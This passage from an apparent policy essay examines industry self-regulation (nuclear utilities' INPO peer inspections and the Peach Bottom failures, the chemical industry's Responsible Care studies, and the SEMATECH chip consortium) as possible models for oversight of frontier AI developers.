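An American plant receives a full peer review roughly every four years, with a smaller visit halfway between reviews. Before the full team arrives, INPO already has the operating data it collects from every plant each month, and some evaluators have watched the staff during a refuelling shutdown, when the workload is heaviest.

A full team has traditionally had 18 to 25 members. Some are INPO staff, and others are "peers", who do similar jobs at other utilities. A maintenance manager from one company may spend the visit watching another company's mechanics. The host plant usually supplies a peer of its own, who can explain local practice. A team of 20 spent two weeks at the Nine Mile Point plant in 2021 and followed jobs in every group on the site, according to a notice to union members (Bradshaw, 2021).

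The team judges the plant against written Performance Objectives and Criteria, which INPO and WANO publish jointly. The criteria cover 15 areas, some technical and some that cut across departments, such as how well the plant learns from its mistakes. The evaluators also put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. A crew that follows the procedures can still do badly if nobody questions a strange reading or the supervisor gets too absorbed in one task to watch the rest of the room.

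The team then records the plant's strengths and its "areas for improvement", each with supporting evidence and causes. Bradshaw reported five strengths and two areas for improvement at Nine Mile Point, which was rated 2 on INPO's scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). INPO said in 2007 that no plant had received a 5 for more than a decade.

The utility's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting, where the team leader can also pass on suspicions too subjective for the written report. The company must respond to each area for improvement with specific commitments, and the next team checks whether it kept them.

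Chief executives also learn something about how their competitors are doing. For their annual workshop in 1983, INPO prepared indicators for every plant, including an overall judgment of its performance, and gave the information to each chief executive. INPO does not make clear whether they all saw one another's results. Its board then decided that the judgment on each plant should go privately to that plant's chief executive, and the judgment later became the numerical grade. INPO keeps the details of each evaluation private, but a utility can compare its operating data with the rest of the industry's at any time, so an executive whose plant keeps shutting down unexpectedly can assume that the others know.

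The written report stays within the utility, with one exception. Members that buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the industry's collective insurer, have authorised INPO to show it their evaluation reports. INPO says NEIL reviews them for anything that could affect a plant's insurability, but doesn't say that a better grade lowers a plant's premium. The inspection could still have financial consequences for the utility, even though the report isn't published.

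INPO increases pressure gradually when a utility ignores its findings. Its chief executive speaks to the utility's chief executive, then if necessary to the utility's board. The utility may also have to explain itself to INPO's board. The last step is suspension from membership, which would limit the utility's ability to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

### Why the utilities went along

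The first reason is that, after Three Mile Island, an accident at the worst plant could lead the public and the government to turn against all utilities, which is why Rees's book is titled *Hostages of Each Other*. INPO likewise says its members support it because they recognize that any one utility's actions affect the rest. It still makes this argument, now telling companies designing new reactors that a serious event at any plant, including theirs, would create problems for the whole industry.

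This motive can be strong. Suppose a utility spends $30,000 to lend an experienced operator for one inspection, and a serious accident at the inspected plant would cost the lender $3 billion in shutdowns and new rules. The loan pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that accident by more than 1 in 100,000. These figures are invented, but an accident would cost so much more than the loan that the true figures could differ a good deal and lending would still be worthwhile.

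Utilities could still borrow staff without lending their own, so INPO requires members to lend staff. Visiting operators also bring home ideas from other plants, which utilities that don't lend staff miss.

The utilities also share reports of things that go wrong. In 2007 INPO counted more than 2,000 reports a year from American plants, or 30 to 40 from each. In one case, a plant reported scoring on a cylinder in an emergency diesel generator, so others could inspect their own generators before they failed. Reports on the most urgent events are now due within six working days. When INPO turns an event into a formal recommendation at one of its top two levels, members must act on it, and inspectors check that they did.

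Peer pressure gives these duties some force. The INPO board members who question a failing executive run similar companies, so it is hard to dismiss them as outsiders. A common professional culture probably helps too. Jeff Place, the executive whom Gallier interviewed, began as a machinist on the US Navy's nuclear submarines and worked at four nuclear stations before joining INPO, so he can talk to operators as a colleague. INPO also trains everyone from first-line supervisors to company directors, which spreads the same expectations through the industry.

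Rees concluded that industry self-regulation can be remarkably effective, and called the nuclear industry's version "communitarian regulation". But the plants were also regulated by the NRC, which can close a plant and so cost its owner money every day it stays shut.

### The warnings at Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, shows what happened when a member would not listen to INPO. The fullest account is a January 1988 letter from Zack Pate, then INPO's president, to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

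INPO found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's two top executives. It criticised managers for being unwilling to confront poor work and noted that many of the problems were old. Because it was worried, it sent the next team early, in December 1985. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low", and the plant received a 5, the worst grade.

The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent another letter about it. A small team checked progress in April 1986, and Pate travelled to Philadelphia that month to express his concern about an error with the reactor's control rods. The next full team, in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

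Government warnings were no more effective. In June 1986 the NRC fined the company $200,000 for repeated errors by licensed operators, and a senior NRC official wrote to the company's chief executive. The NRC's chairman met him privately in November.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered both reactors shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. In its own investigation, the company later collected accounts of video games and paper-ball fights in the control room, and of one occasion when everyone there was asleep. INPO's visitors had seen weak supervision for years, but apparently not this behavior. The company had hired six General Electric engineers in late 1986 to make the operators more professional. These engineers reported the behavior to management first, without success, and then to the NRC.

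Even the shutdown did not immediately change the company's mind. Its executives blamed the plant's operators, while INPO blamed the company's leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reports that the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, told the executives at a public meeting in September 1987 that sloppy management was at fault, and that his spokesman called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had heard Zech give. INPO graded the plant 5 again that month. When INPO presented its findings in October, the chief executive asked why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

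By then the shutdown was expensive, and the state's consumer advocate was contesting the company's attempt to recover the cost of replacement electricity (Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, 1987). In a letter of January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked for copies to go to every director, the plant's co-owners, NEIL and the NRC. Austin replied that the letter raised no new substantive issues, but he accepted that senior management was responsible. He resigned on 3 February, after the criticism became public, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019).

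INPO had therefore detected the problem more than two years before the shutdown and more than three years before Austin's resignation. But no punishment followed, because INPO kept sending its evidence to the executives it was criticising, who could ignore it with little consequence. The insurance link did not help much either. NEIL had made access to INPO's reports a condition of cover, and the company had agreed in November 1984, a month before the first bad evaluation, but Pate's chronology records no action by NEIL before the shutdown.

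INPO's later pressure may have contributed to the change of leadership, but by then the reactors had been closed for ten months and the NRC was refusing to let them restart. We cannot know whether the board would have taken the same letter seriously while the plant was still earning money.

### How much safer the plants became

The industry's record improved enormously after 1980. These figures come from INPO, and the first two rows give the median American reactor.

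| | 1980 | 1990 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of full output the reactor was able to produce | 63% | 72% | 90% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation | 7.3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Workplace accidents per 200,000 hours worked | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Workers' collective radiation exposure also fell, to about a seventh of its earlier level. INPO said it was proud to have contributed to these improvements but did not take credit for them.

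That modesty is justified because every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* credits tougher regulation and enforcement, and traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who taught themselves enough engineering to challenge individual plants. The American Nuclear Society's *An Ethos of Nuclear Reactor Safety* credits the whole community of designers, operators and regulators.

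Companies also gained a commercial reason to prevent breakdowns as states opened electricity markets to competition, because an idle reactor became a more direct loss to its owner. Plant closures further complicate comparisons with more recent years. Thirteen American reactors closed permanently between 2013 and 2022, when the industry was under economic pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy*. If those reactors were worse than average, the industry's average would have risen even if no surviving reactor improved.

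The indicators also measure routine reliability better than disaster risk. In 2002, when the typical reactor had few or no automatic shutdowns in a year, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had badly damaged the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO, which had been inspecting plants for more than twenty years, blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry. It then had managers and supervisors at every American nuclear station study the case so that they could learn from the near miss.

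Peer inspection lasted and became a normal part of running a plant during a period of great improvement. It very likely helped, since inspectors repeatedly found specific faults that the plants then fixed, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened under the NRC alone.

### Should the grades be secret?

People who live near a nuclear plant have an interest in knowing that other operators consider it badly run, but nobody told Peach Bottom's neighbours when it received the worst grade. Publicity might also have made the company act sooner, because its executives endured years of private criticism but the president resigned within weeks once the criticism became public.

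The argument for secrecy is that inspectors depend on what people tell them. A shift supervisor who knows that a report could appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit has good reason to show inspectors only the parts of the plant that are in good order. Companies would also argue over every word of a public grade, and inspectors might become reluctant to give a 4 or a 5. INPO's members agree not to use its reports for commercial advantage and to keep them out of litigation. If competitors could use the results in sales pitches, members would presumably lend fewer people and report fewer mistakes.

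Confidentiality is not enough to produce candour, however. Philadelphia Electric had all the confidentiality INPO could offer but still resisted showing INPO the records of its internal investigation. Pate had to insist that a safety organisation had a right to see them.

INPO's rules limit the secrecy in a few ways. If its staff discover a violation that a plant was legally required to report but did not, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. NRC employees may watch some evaluations if the plant agrees. In its 2007 account, INPO also encouraged plants to let the NRC read the reports on site. This may be safer for the plants than sending copies to Washington, since the NRC (2020) lists INPO's evaluations of the Hatch and Browns Ferry plants from the early 1980s among documents it released after a freedom-of-information request.

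With this access, the regulator might be tempted to let INPO do part of its job. A member of Congress raised that concern, and the GAO, Congress's audit office, examined it in 1991. A regulator that relied on reports it could not publish would be hard for the public to hold to account.

A reasonable compromise would keep the detailed findings private but disclose when a plant had stayed in the lowest category for, say, two consecutive evaluations. Staff could still speak freely about ordinary faults, and a company like Philadelphia Electric would know it had limited time to respond. The same rule could apply to embedded evaluators at AI developers.

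### What the utilities had that AI developers lack

When the utilities founded INPO, most of them sold electricity in their own territories, often as monopolies. A company in Pennsylvania could teach one in Georgia to run a reactor better without losing customers. A frontier AI developer that helps a rival make its model more reliable may also help that model sell better. INPO did survive when parts of the electricity market opened to competition, so separate markets may matter more for starting such an arrangement than for keeping it going. But by then the utilities had been working together for about two decades, and running a plant better does not make its electricity any different from a competitor's.

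Companies designing new kinds of reactor may be the closest modern parallel, since they compete for investors and guard their designs. Gallier reports that INPO is drafting nondisclosure agreements so that it can talk to some of them, and has had little contact with others, particularly developers of very small reactors.

American plants were also similar enough for operators to learn from each other's experience. Nearly all of the country's commercial reactors use ordinary water as a coolant, and even plants with different reactors often have similar pumps, turbines and generators. A reactor also runs for decades, so an inspector can return two years later to the same machine. An AI developer may have replaced its best model several times by then. Inspections of how the company works, such as whether anyone reads the alerts about its agents, would stay relevant longer than tests of one model.

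The third advantage was the NRC, whose licence a utility needs to operate. Its order of March 1987 achieved what INPO's letters had not. Frontier developers in the United States need no such licence, so a company that ignores its evaluators can keep selling its models. Chemical makers, who faced a similar threat to their shared reputation, tried self-regulation with much weaker sanctions than the nuclear industry had.

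Insurance could replace a little of that pressure. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation, but that competition for market share leads each of them to do too little about that risk. He proposes that the law require the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised mutual insurer that they would own together. He does not expect them to form one voluntarily. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he may have a commercial interest in the idea. Still, a mutual insurer would have a strong reason to read the evaluators' reports. Judging by Peach Bottom, it would probably also need to be willing to cancel a member's cover after a bad report.

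## Chemical makers and the Responsible Care programme

On 3 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Chemical companies that had nothing to do with the leak soon found that the public and insurers held it against them too. In the United States they responded with Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that set many requirements for its members but, for more than a decade, did not require outside checks on compliance. But American plants had to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could later compare members with non-members, which was impossible with INPO.

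### One reputation for the whole industry

The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990 (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The industry's own polls showed that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one chemical company from another. Insurers became wary of anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites a Dow vice president who recalled realising that his company could have the best record in the world and still suffer from another company's accident.

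This kind of distrust seems to lead trade associations to regulate their own members. Jennifer Nash surveyed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public and government thought were unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Responsible Care dates from the mid-1980s, and chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it by 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, ratified the American version in October 1989, and from 1990 the association required its members to adopt it. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output. A handful of sulphuric acid producers had founded it in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation.

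### Promises without inspectors

Members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergencies and relations with neighbours, pollution, production safety, workers' health, distribution, and the use of products after sale. They specified procedures but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify their size, so a company could comply by redesigning a production line or by using less paper in its offices.

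Each company assessed its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would revoke the membership of any company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board consisted of executives from the member companies, and competition law often limits the penalties rivals can agree to impose on one another. INPO, by contrast, sent its own inspectors and was backed by a regulator that could close a plant.

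The programme still had some ways to influence its members. The association held thousands of meetings, where executives of lagging companies could expect some embarrassment. Engineers could learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Managers might also come to believe in the principles in the codes, for instance that a plant's neighbours deserve a say in how it runs. King and Lenox wanted to know whether these gentler pressures were enough.

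### Members and non-members compared

The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of emissions from plants that handle more than a set amount of listed chemicals. The sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, including three years before the programme started. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

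The inventory includes both chemical weapons and food colouring, so total pounds emitted would be a misleading measure. King and Lenox therefore weighted each of 246 chemicals by how small a spill triggers an official emergency response. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, because those are the amounts that trigger a response. The researchers then estimated how much a plant would normally emit in a given year, based on its number of employees and its branch of the industry. A plant's score was the difference between its emissions and that estimate, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

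The members turned out to be dirtier than non-members of similar size making similar products. They also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, to specialise in chemicals and to have well-known names. (King and Lenox measured fame by asking business students which companies they recognised.)

Members also improved more slowly, falling behind non-members by about 0.045 points a year, where one point is a standard deviation among comparable plants. The gap was small but statistically significant. A second method compared each firm with itself over time, which removes any permanent difference between firms but relies only on the few that joined or left during the study. The estimated effect of membership was still negative but no longer significant. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, and more confident that it had not helped.

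The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. Lenox attributed the long-run improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, possibly because the programme drew critics' attention away from members and towards other firms.

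There are more innocent explanations. If members reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, they would have looked dirtier than they were. They may also have already made the easy cuts. In addition, the study measured only emissions, while most of the codes dealt with other matters.

### Why a weak scheme attracts the wrong members

A scheme with weak entry rules tends to attract the members who most need its good name, a problem called adverse selection. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004), Lenox treats it as one of the main challenges for industry self-regulation, along with free riding and moral hazard (here, joining and then making less effort). The following invented example shows how adverse selection works, with figures in millions of dollars a year.

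| | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the programme's good name | 4 | 6 |
| Membership dues | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of really meeting the codes | 1 | 8 |
| Gain from joining if nobody checks | 3 | 5 |
| Gain from joining if the programme expels cheats | 2 | −3 |

The dirty firm values the reputation that comes with membership more because it faces more lawsuits and protests. If nobody checks, both firms can skip the work, and the dirty one gains more from joining. If dues rise to 5, only the dirty firm joins. A credible threat to expel firms that skip the work reverses this, because the dirty firm would have to spend 8 to keep a reputation worth 6 to it. Outsiders can then learn something about a company from whether it is a member.

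Expulsion therefore affects who applies as well as who stays. Lenox draws on a 2003 paper in which he and Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, some with the power to expel members and some without.

The Responsible Care figures are only partial evidence of adverse selection. Most of the 1990 members had not chosen the programme separately, because they already belonged to the trade association when it made the programme compulsory. The firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test, and they were also dirtier than the firms that stayed out. But so were the firms that left, and King and Lenox found no sign that polluters were rushing to join or that clean companies were leaving to protect their reputations.

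After an accident, a member could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. King and Lenox call this a "smoke screen", because companies that would otherwise have responded to public pressure in visibly different ways now looked alike. Membership can hide these differences only while outsiders can't measure the companies' performance for themselves.

### A second attempt at measuring the effect

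Adverse selection also makes the programme's effect hard to estimate. If firms join because they find pollution hard to cut, they will improve slowly whatever the programme does. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which firms join. They used instrumental variables, which affect whether a firm joins but should not otherwise affect how much a particular plant pollutes.

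One set of these variables described the firm's other plants. If local politicians force Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less because it has already done some of the work, so its Louisiana plant is more likely to be in the programme too. But the New Jersey politicians have no direct influence on emissions in Louisiana. If plants like the Louisiana one become cleaner or dirtier when their firms are forced to clean up plants elsewhere, the programme is the likely reason. Another variable was whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

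The study covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline.

There are reasons to be cautious about that estimate. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured air pollution per employee in a somewhat smaller sample, and its main result was not statistically significant, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. The method also assumes that a plant learns nothing useful from a clean-up at another plant with the same owner, which is a strong assumption when big companies employ environmental engineers to spread such lessons. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested their instruments and found no sign of a problem,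 but such tests cannot prove that the assumption holds.

The two versions agree that the programme did not bring a large reduction in pollution. Whether it actually made things worse is still uncertain.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found much more favourable results for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

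The first estimate is more than four times the second, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Still, companies in the programme plausibly took more care over accidents than over routine pollution. An explosion can kill workers, stop production and attract news coverage, while a slight rise in emissions is mostly just recorded in a database. The programme also arose out of fear of another Bhopal, so its members would naturally put more effort into preventing accidents.

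### What an accident cost the neighbours

Barnett and King measured the shared reputation by how one company's accident affected the share prices of others. They collected 92 accidents that injured or killed someone at chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, leaving out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each of 735 companies with chemical operations, they compared the share price over the five days after an accident with the price they would otherwise have expected.

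The company responsible lost about 1% of its value on average. Other companies with plants in the same branch of the industry also lost value, and the amount depended on the period.

| Period | Loss to other firms from an average accident | Share of the study's observations |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% | 4% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% | 17% |
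| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible | 79% |

For a company worth $10 billion, a 1.1% loss after an accident at a plant it does not own amounts to $110 million. The middle period is therefore good evidence that a shared reputation can cost companies substantial sums. The figure for the years before Bhopal is less reliable because so few of the observations come from those years.

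Barnett and King tested whether the later drop came from people forgetting Bhopal, and found no significant sign that the harm faded steadily with time. They also found that after 1989, an accident at a member's plant did less harm to other companies. Once they allowed for this, there was no clear evidence of any other benefit to the industry. A general recovery in the industry's image is therefore a less likely explanation, though other changes in the period could still have contributed.

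When an accident happened elsewhere, members' shares fell as much as those of companies outside the programme. Investors evidently did not treat membership as proof that a company was safer.

### How a weak scheme keeps its members

Barnett and King think communication explains the result. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. It also improved its emergency centre, which put rescue workers in touch with people who knew the chemicals involved. Communication can help even if plants don't emit less. Neighbours who already understand that a plant has risks learn little from a small leak, and if the company quickly explains what happened, fewer people will assume the worst about every other plant.

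Calming the public need not be dishonest. Some of the fear after Bhopal was probably exaggerated, and a city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had learned of precautions he had not known about. But a company with poor precautions can calm the public just as well, as long as nobody finds out how poor they are.

King and Lenox compare this with fishing. If fishermen agree to catch less and then cheat, the fish disappear and all the fishermen suffer. Chemical companies suffer from their own pollution mainly when it damages their reputation, so their association can help them either by reducing pollution or by improving their public image, which may well be cheaper.

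A programme like this has to keep its members, since firms outside it also benefit from a calmer public without contributing. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* points out that such free riding may lead firms to leave and the arrangement to collapse. Yet Responsible Care gained members during the 1990s.

Large companies have a financial reason to stay. Suppose the programme saves the industry $100 million a year, and a company that makes up a fifth of the industry receives $20 million of that. If its departure would make the programme a quarter less effective, leaving would cost it $5 million a year, probably far more than its dues. A company with 1% of the industry, whose departure would make the programme 1% less effective, would lose only $10,000 a year. It needs another reason to stay, such as the association's lobbying or the legal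 protection that membership provides.

Neither company has to reduce its emissions to receive these benefits. With nobody checking, the threat of punishment has no effect, but the programme survives because its benefits come from what outsiders believe. Members also have a reason to resist stricter rules, since the public would learn from an expulsion that the industry had a bad company in it and that the programme had been protecting it.

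A safety organisation for AI developers could have the same problem, and it would be harder to detect. King and Lenox needed ten years of emissions data that the law required companies to publish. The Frontier Model Forum publishes no results by company, so outsiders could not make a similar comparison of its members' internal safety work.

### Did compulsory certification help?

By 2002 the American association was rebuilding the programme. It replaced the old codes with a single management system and added compulsory security rules with outside verification, as the industry told the Duke Chronicle in response to the research. From 2005, an independent party also had to certify that each member met the programme's requirements.

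Embarrassing research was only one of the reasons for certification. Government rules had also caught up with the programme. According to Quality Digest, only 25% of Responsible Care went beyond what the law required by 2002, compared with 87% in 1988. Performance had levelled off in some areas, and critics wanted independent oversight. Members argued hotly about certification. The American association would be the first to introduce it among the 52 running the programme around the world.

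Andrew King was optimistic about the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he cited a federal report that said his work with Lenox had helped the programme "achieve its promise". He also argued that effective programmes need impartial checks, which certification supplied, and some outside power to discipline members, such as pressure groups or the threat of regulation.

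Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found that compulsory certification had no statistically discernible effect on members' emissions on average. They followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared the change in members' emissions after certification became compulsory with the change at other chemical plants over the same years. Several versions of the analysis gave the same result.

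*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants over the same period and also found no statistically significant average effect.

These findings make a dramatic improvement unlikely, at least in emissions, but do not rule out a modest one. The two studies share two researchers and cover the same period, so the second does not confirm the first fully independently. Members also knew by 2002 that the programme was changing. If some of them cut emissions early, the years before 2005 would already include part of the benefit, and certification would look less effective than it was. The data end in 2010, about five years after the requirement began, and may miss later improvements because chemical plants replace their equipment slowly.

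The accident result is the weaker of the two because accidents are rare. If Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's higher estimate is right, the rate at members' plants had already fallen to about 1.3 accidents per 100 plants a year before certification. Even if certification had prevented a quarter of those, researchers would need a very large sample to detect the change.

A simpler possibility is that the certifiers were checking the wrong thing. A company can have an excellent management system and still set itself easy targets for pollution. The original codes had the same weakness. Auditing an AI developer would probably make just as little difference if the auditor only confirmed that the developer has a procedure for testing its models, without looking at what the tests found or whether anyone delayed a release because of them.

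## Chip makers build a joint research and testing consortium

SEMATECH, a research consortium that American chip makers founded in 1987, spent much of its money improving and testing machines that its members bought from other companies. Responsible Care, by contrast, relied on chemical companies to judge their own conduct. SEMATECH's members were direct rivals, unlike most of the utilities in INPO. The federal government paid about half the cost until 1996, and the members then kept the consortium going with their own money.

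### Fourteen rivals and a common threat

Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading semiconductor producer in 1985. A Defense Department task force then compared the two countries in 25 semiconductor products and processes. According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), it found Japanese companies ahead in 12, American companies ahead in five and the rest roughly level. The task force warned that American weapons depended on this technology. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) explains that many Americans believed joint research in the late 1970s had helped Japan's chip makers. American companies decided to try something similar, and a 1984 law had already reduced the antitrust risk.

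Fourteen companies joined, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. Together they had about 80% of the country's chip-making capacity. Congress allowed the Defense Department to contribute up to $100 million a year, as long as the members paid at least half the budget.

Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). A company with sales of $50 million would therefore have paid 2%, and one with sales of $3 billion only 0.5%. Many smaller chip makers said they could not afford to join.

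Members promised full funding for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. Each company therefore knew that its rivals would still be members the following year, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had no such assurance about each other after their pilot.

Members also lent staff, as the nuclear utilities do. By September 1989, members had 181 employees working at SEMATECH in Austin, Texas, usually for two years. SEMATECH could not hire them permanently without their employer's consent, so a company could send good engineers without worrying that SEMATECH would keep them.

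Every member had a seat on the board. The companies that supplied the industry's equipment and materials shared one seat, and DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, attended without a vote. Congress deliberately limited the department's power to change the research programme.

Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH, which turned down a Japanese-owned applicant in 1988. Irwin and Klenow say the applicant was Hitachi's American subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang say it was NEC.

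### From a shared factory to shared machines

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, building a chip production line and using it to demonstrate advanced manufacturing methods, according to GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992). Making a chip takes more than 100 steps, in which machines build hundreds of copies of a circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer. Manufacturers can test the chips only at the end, so their costs depend heavily on yield, the share of chips that work.

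Some of what SEMATECH learned was easy to pass on. In November 1988, more than 200 people from member companies attended a workshop on the design of SEMATECH's clean room, the dust-free area where machines make the chips. Six of the companies planned to use the design in their own factories.

Work inside the clean room was more sensitive. A company that gets 80 good chips from a wafer while its rivals get 60 has a large cost advantage, which it would lose by explaining its methods. SEMATECH had rules for handling members' confidential information, but it could not easily get an engineer to share a useful trick that nobody else knew about.

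Some of this secrecy protected very little. GAO reported that once members began discussing their manufacturing problems, they often found they had been guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar faults.

SEMATECH changed its strategy in 1989, after an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. Orders that low threatened the suppliers' survival. GAO attributes the change to this study and does not mention secrecy. Still, it was easier for rivals to work together to help a supplier build a better machine than to compare their own production methods.

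Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, according to figures Irwin and Klenow cite. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of the capacity of its expensive factory. GAO thought that with better planning, SEMATECH might have built a cheaper one designed for testing individual machines instead of running a whole production line.

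LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving cash to equipment companies. So at least some members had wanted to cooperate on manufacturing processes, even though that work was more sensitive.

### How rivals tested a machine together

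Every large chip maker needs steppers, for example, which are machines that line up a wafer with a patterned mask and shine light through the mask to print part of the circuit. If each company tests a new stepper model separately, they all pay to find the same faults.

At SEMATECH, a project to develop a machine like this began with a specification of what the machine had to do. The supplier then delivered one to Austin, often after sharing the development costs with SEMATECH. Engineers measured its performance (characterisation) and then decided whether it was good enough for production (qualification), using methods the members had agreed on for both stages. In some cases, a member also tried the improved machine on its own production line, which might reveal faults the test factory had missed.

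Suppose a thorough test of a new chip-making machine costs $3 million. Fourteen companies testing it separately would spend $42 million. If they shared one test and each then spent $500,000 checking that the machine suited its own factory, the total would be $10 million. The supplier would also get one list of faults to fix instead of 14 lists that might conflict.

Joint testing concentrated on knowledge that members could share without losing much of an advantage. A report that a stepper drifts out of alignment mainly describes the supplier's product. Competitors could not learn from it how Intel designs its processors or fits the stepper into a process with a hundred other steps. In *Sematech*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) estimated that most knowledge about producing chips stays inside the company that acquires it, though a significant fraction spills over to others.

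It also helped companies that had not paid for it, since a supplier could sell the improved machine to anyone. SEMATECH at first forbade suppliers from selling such machines to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly. Japan bought 42% of the world's chip-making equipment in 1991, and a rule that kept American suppliers out of that market for a year could damage the companies SEMATECH was trying to save.

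SEMATECH dropped the ban in 1991. Members kept the right to order first, which could get them a new machine six to nine months before anyone else. This right was a weaker defence against free riding than the ban, but it did much less harm to the suppliers.

### Did a norm of giving hold it together?

The best-known explanation of how the rivals learned to cooperate is Browning, Beyer and Shetler's *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry* (1995). They observed work at SEMATECH, interviewed people and read its records. They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the material collected instead of starting with a hypothesis to test. They grouped the events and behaviour into three categories, one of which covered the causes of the consortium's early disorder.

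In their account, some individuals and companies contributed early on without receiving anything specific in return. Others responded by contributing too, and giving became the norm. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, had come out of retirement to run SEMATECH. Browning told MIT Technology Review (2011) that Noyce's egalitarian style at first caused some chaos and frustration among SEMATECH's managers but encouraged them to experiment.

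This explanation fits the stag hunt well, because a company that contributes before it has to gives its rivals a reason to expect cooperation. The norm would have mattered most for what a contract could not specify. SEMATECH could require a member to pay 1% of its sales, but it could not require the member to send its best engineers or make them speak frankly once they arrived. At least one member chose its candidates carefully, screening seven applicants for each one it sent to Austin for an interview.

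However, members also had selfish reasons to send good people. Engineers brought useful knowledge home, and 14 of the 19 returning employees whom GAO interviewed called their time at SEMATECH valuable or very valuable. The first chapter of Browning and Judy Shetler's later book, *Sematech* (2000), is listed as "Long-Established Relations Drive Cooperation". Noyce and other industry leaders had founded a trade association ten years before SEMATECH and had already set up a joint research programme through it, so some of the trust may have come before the gifts.

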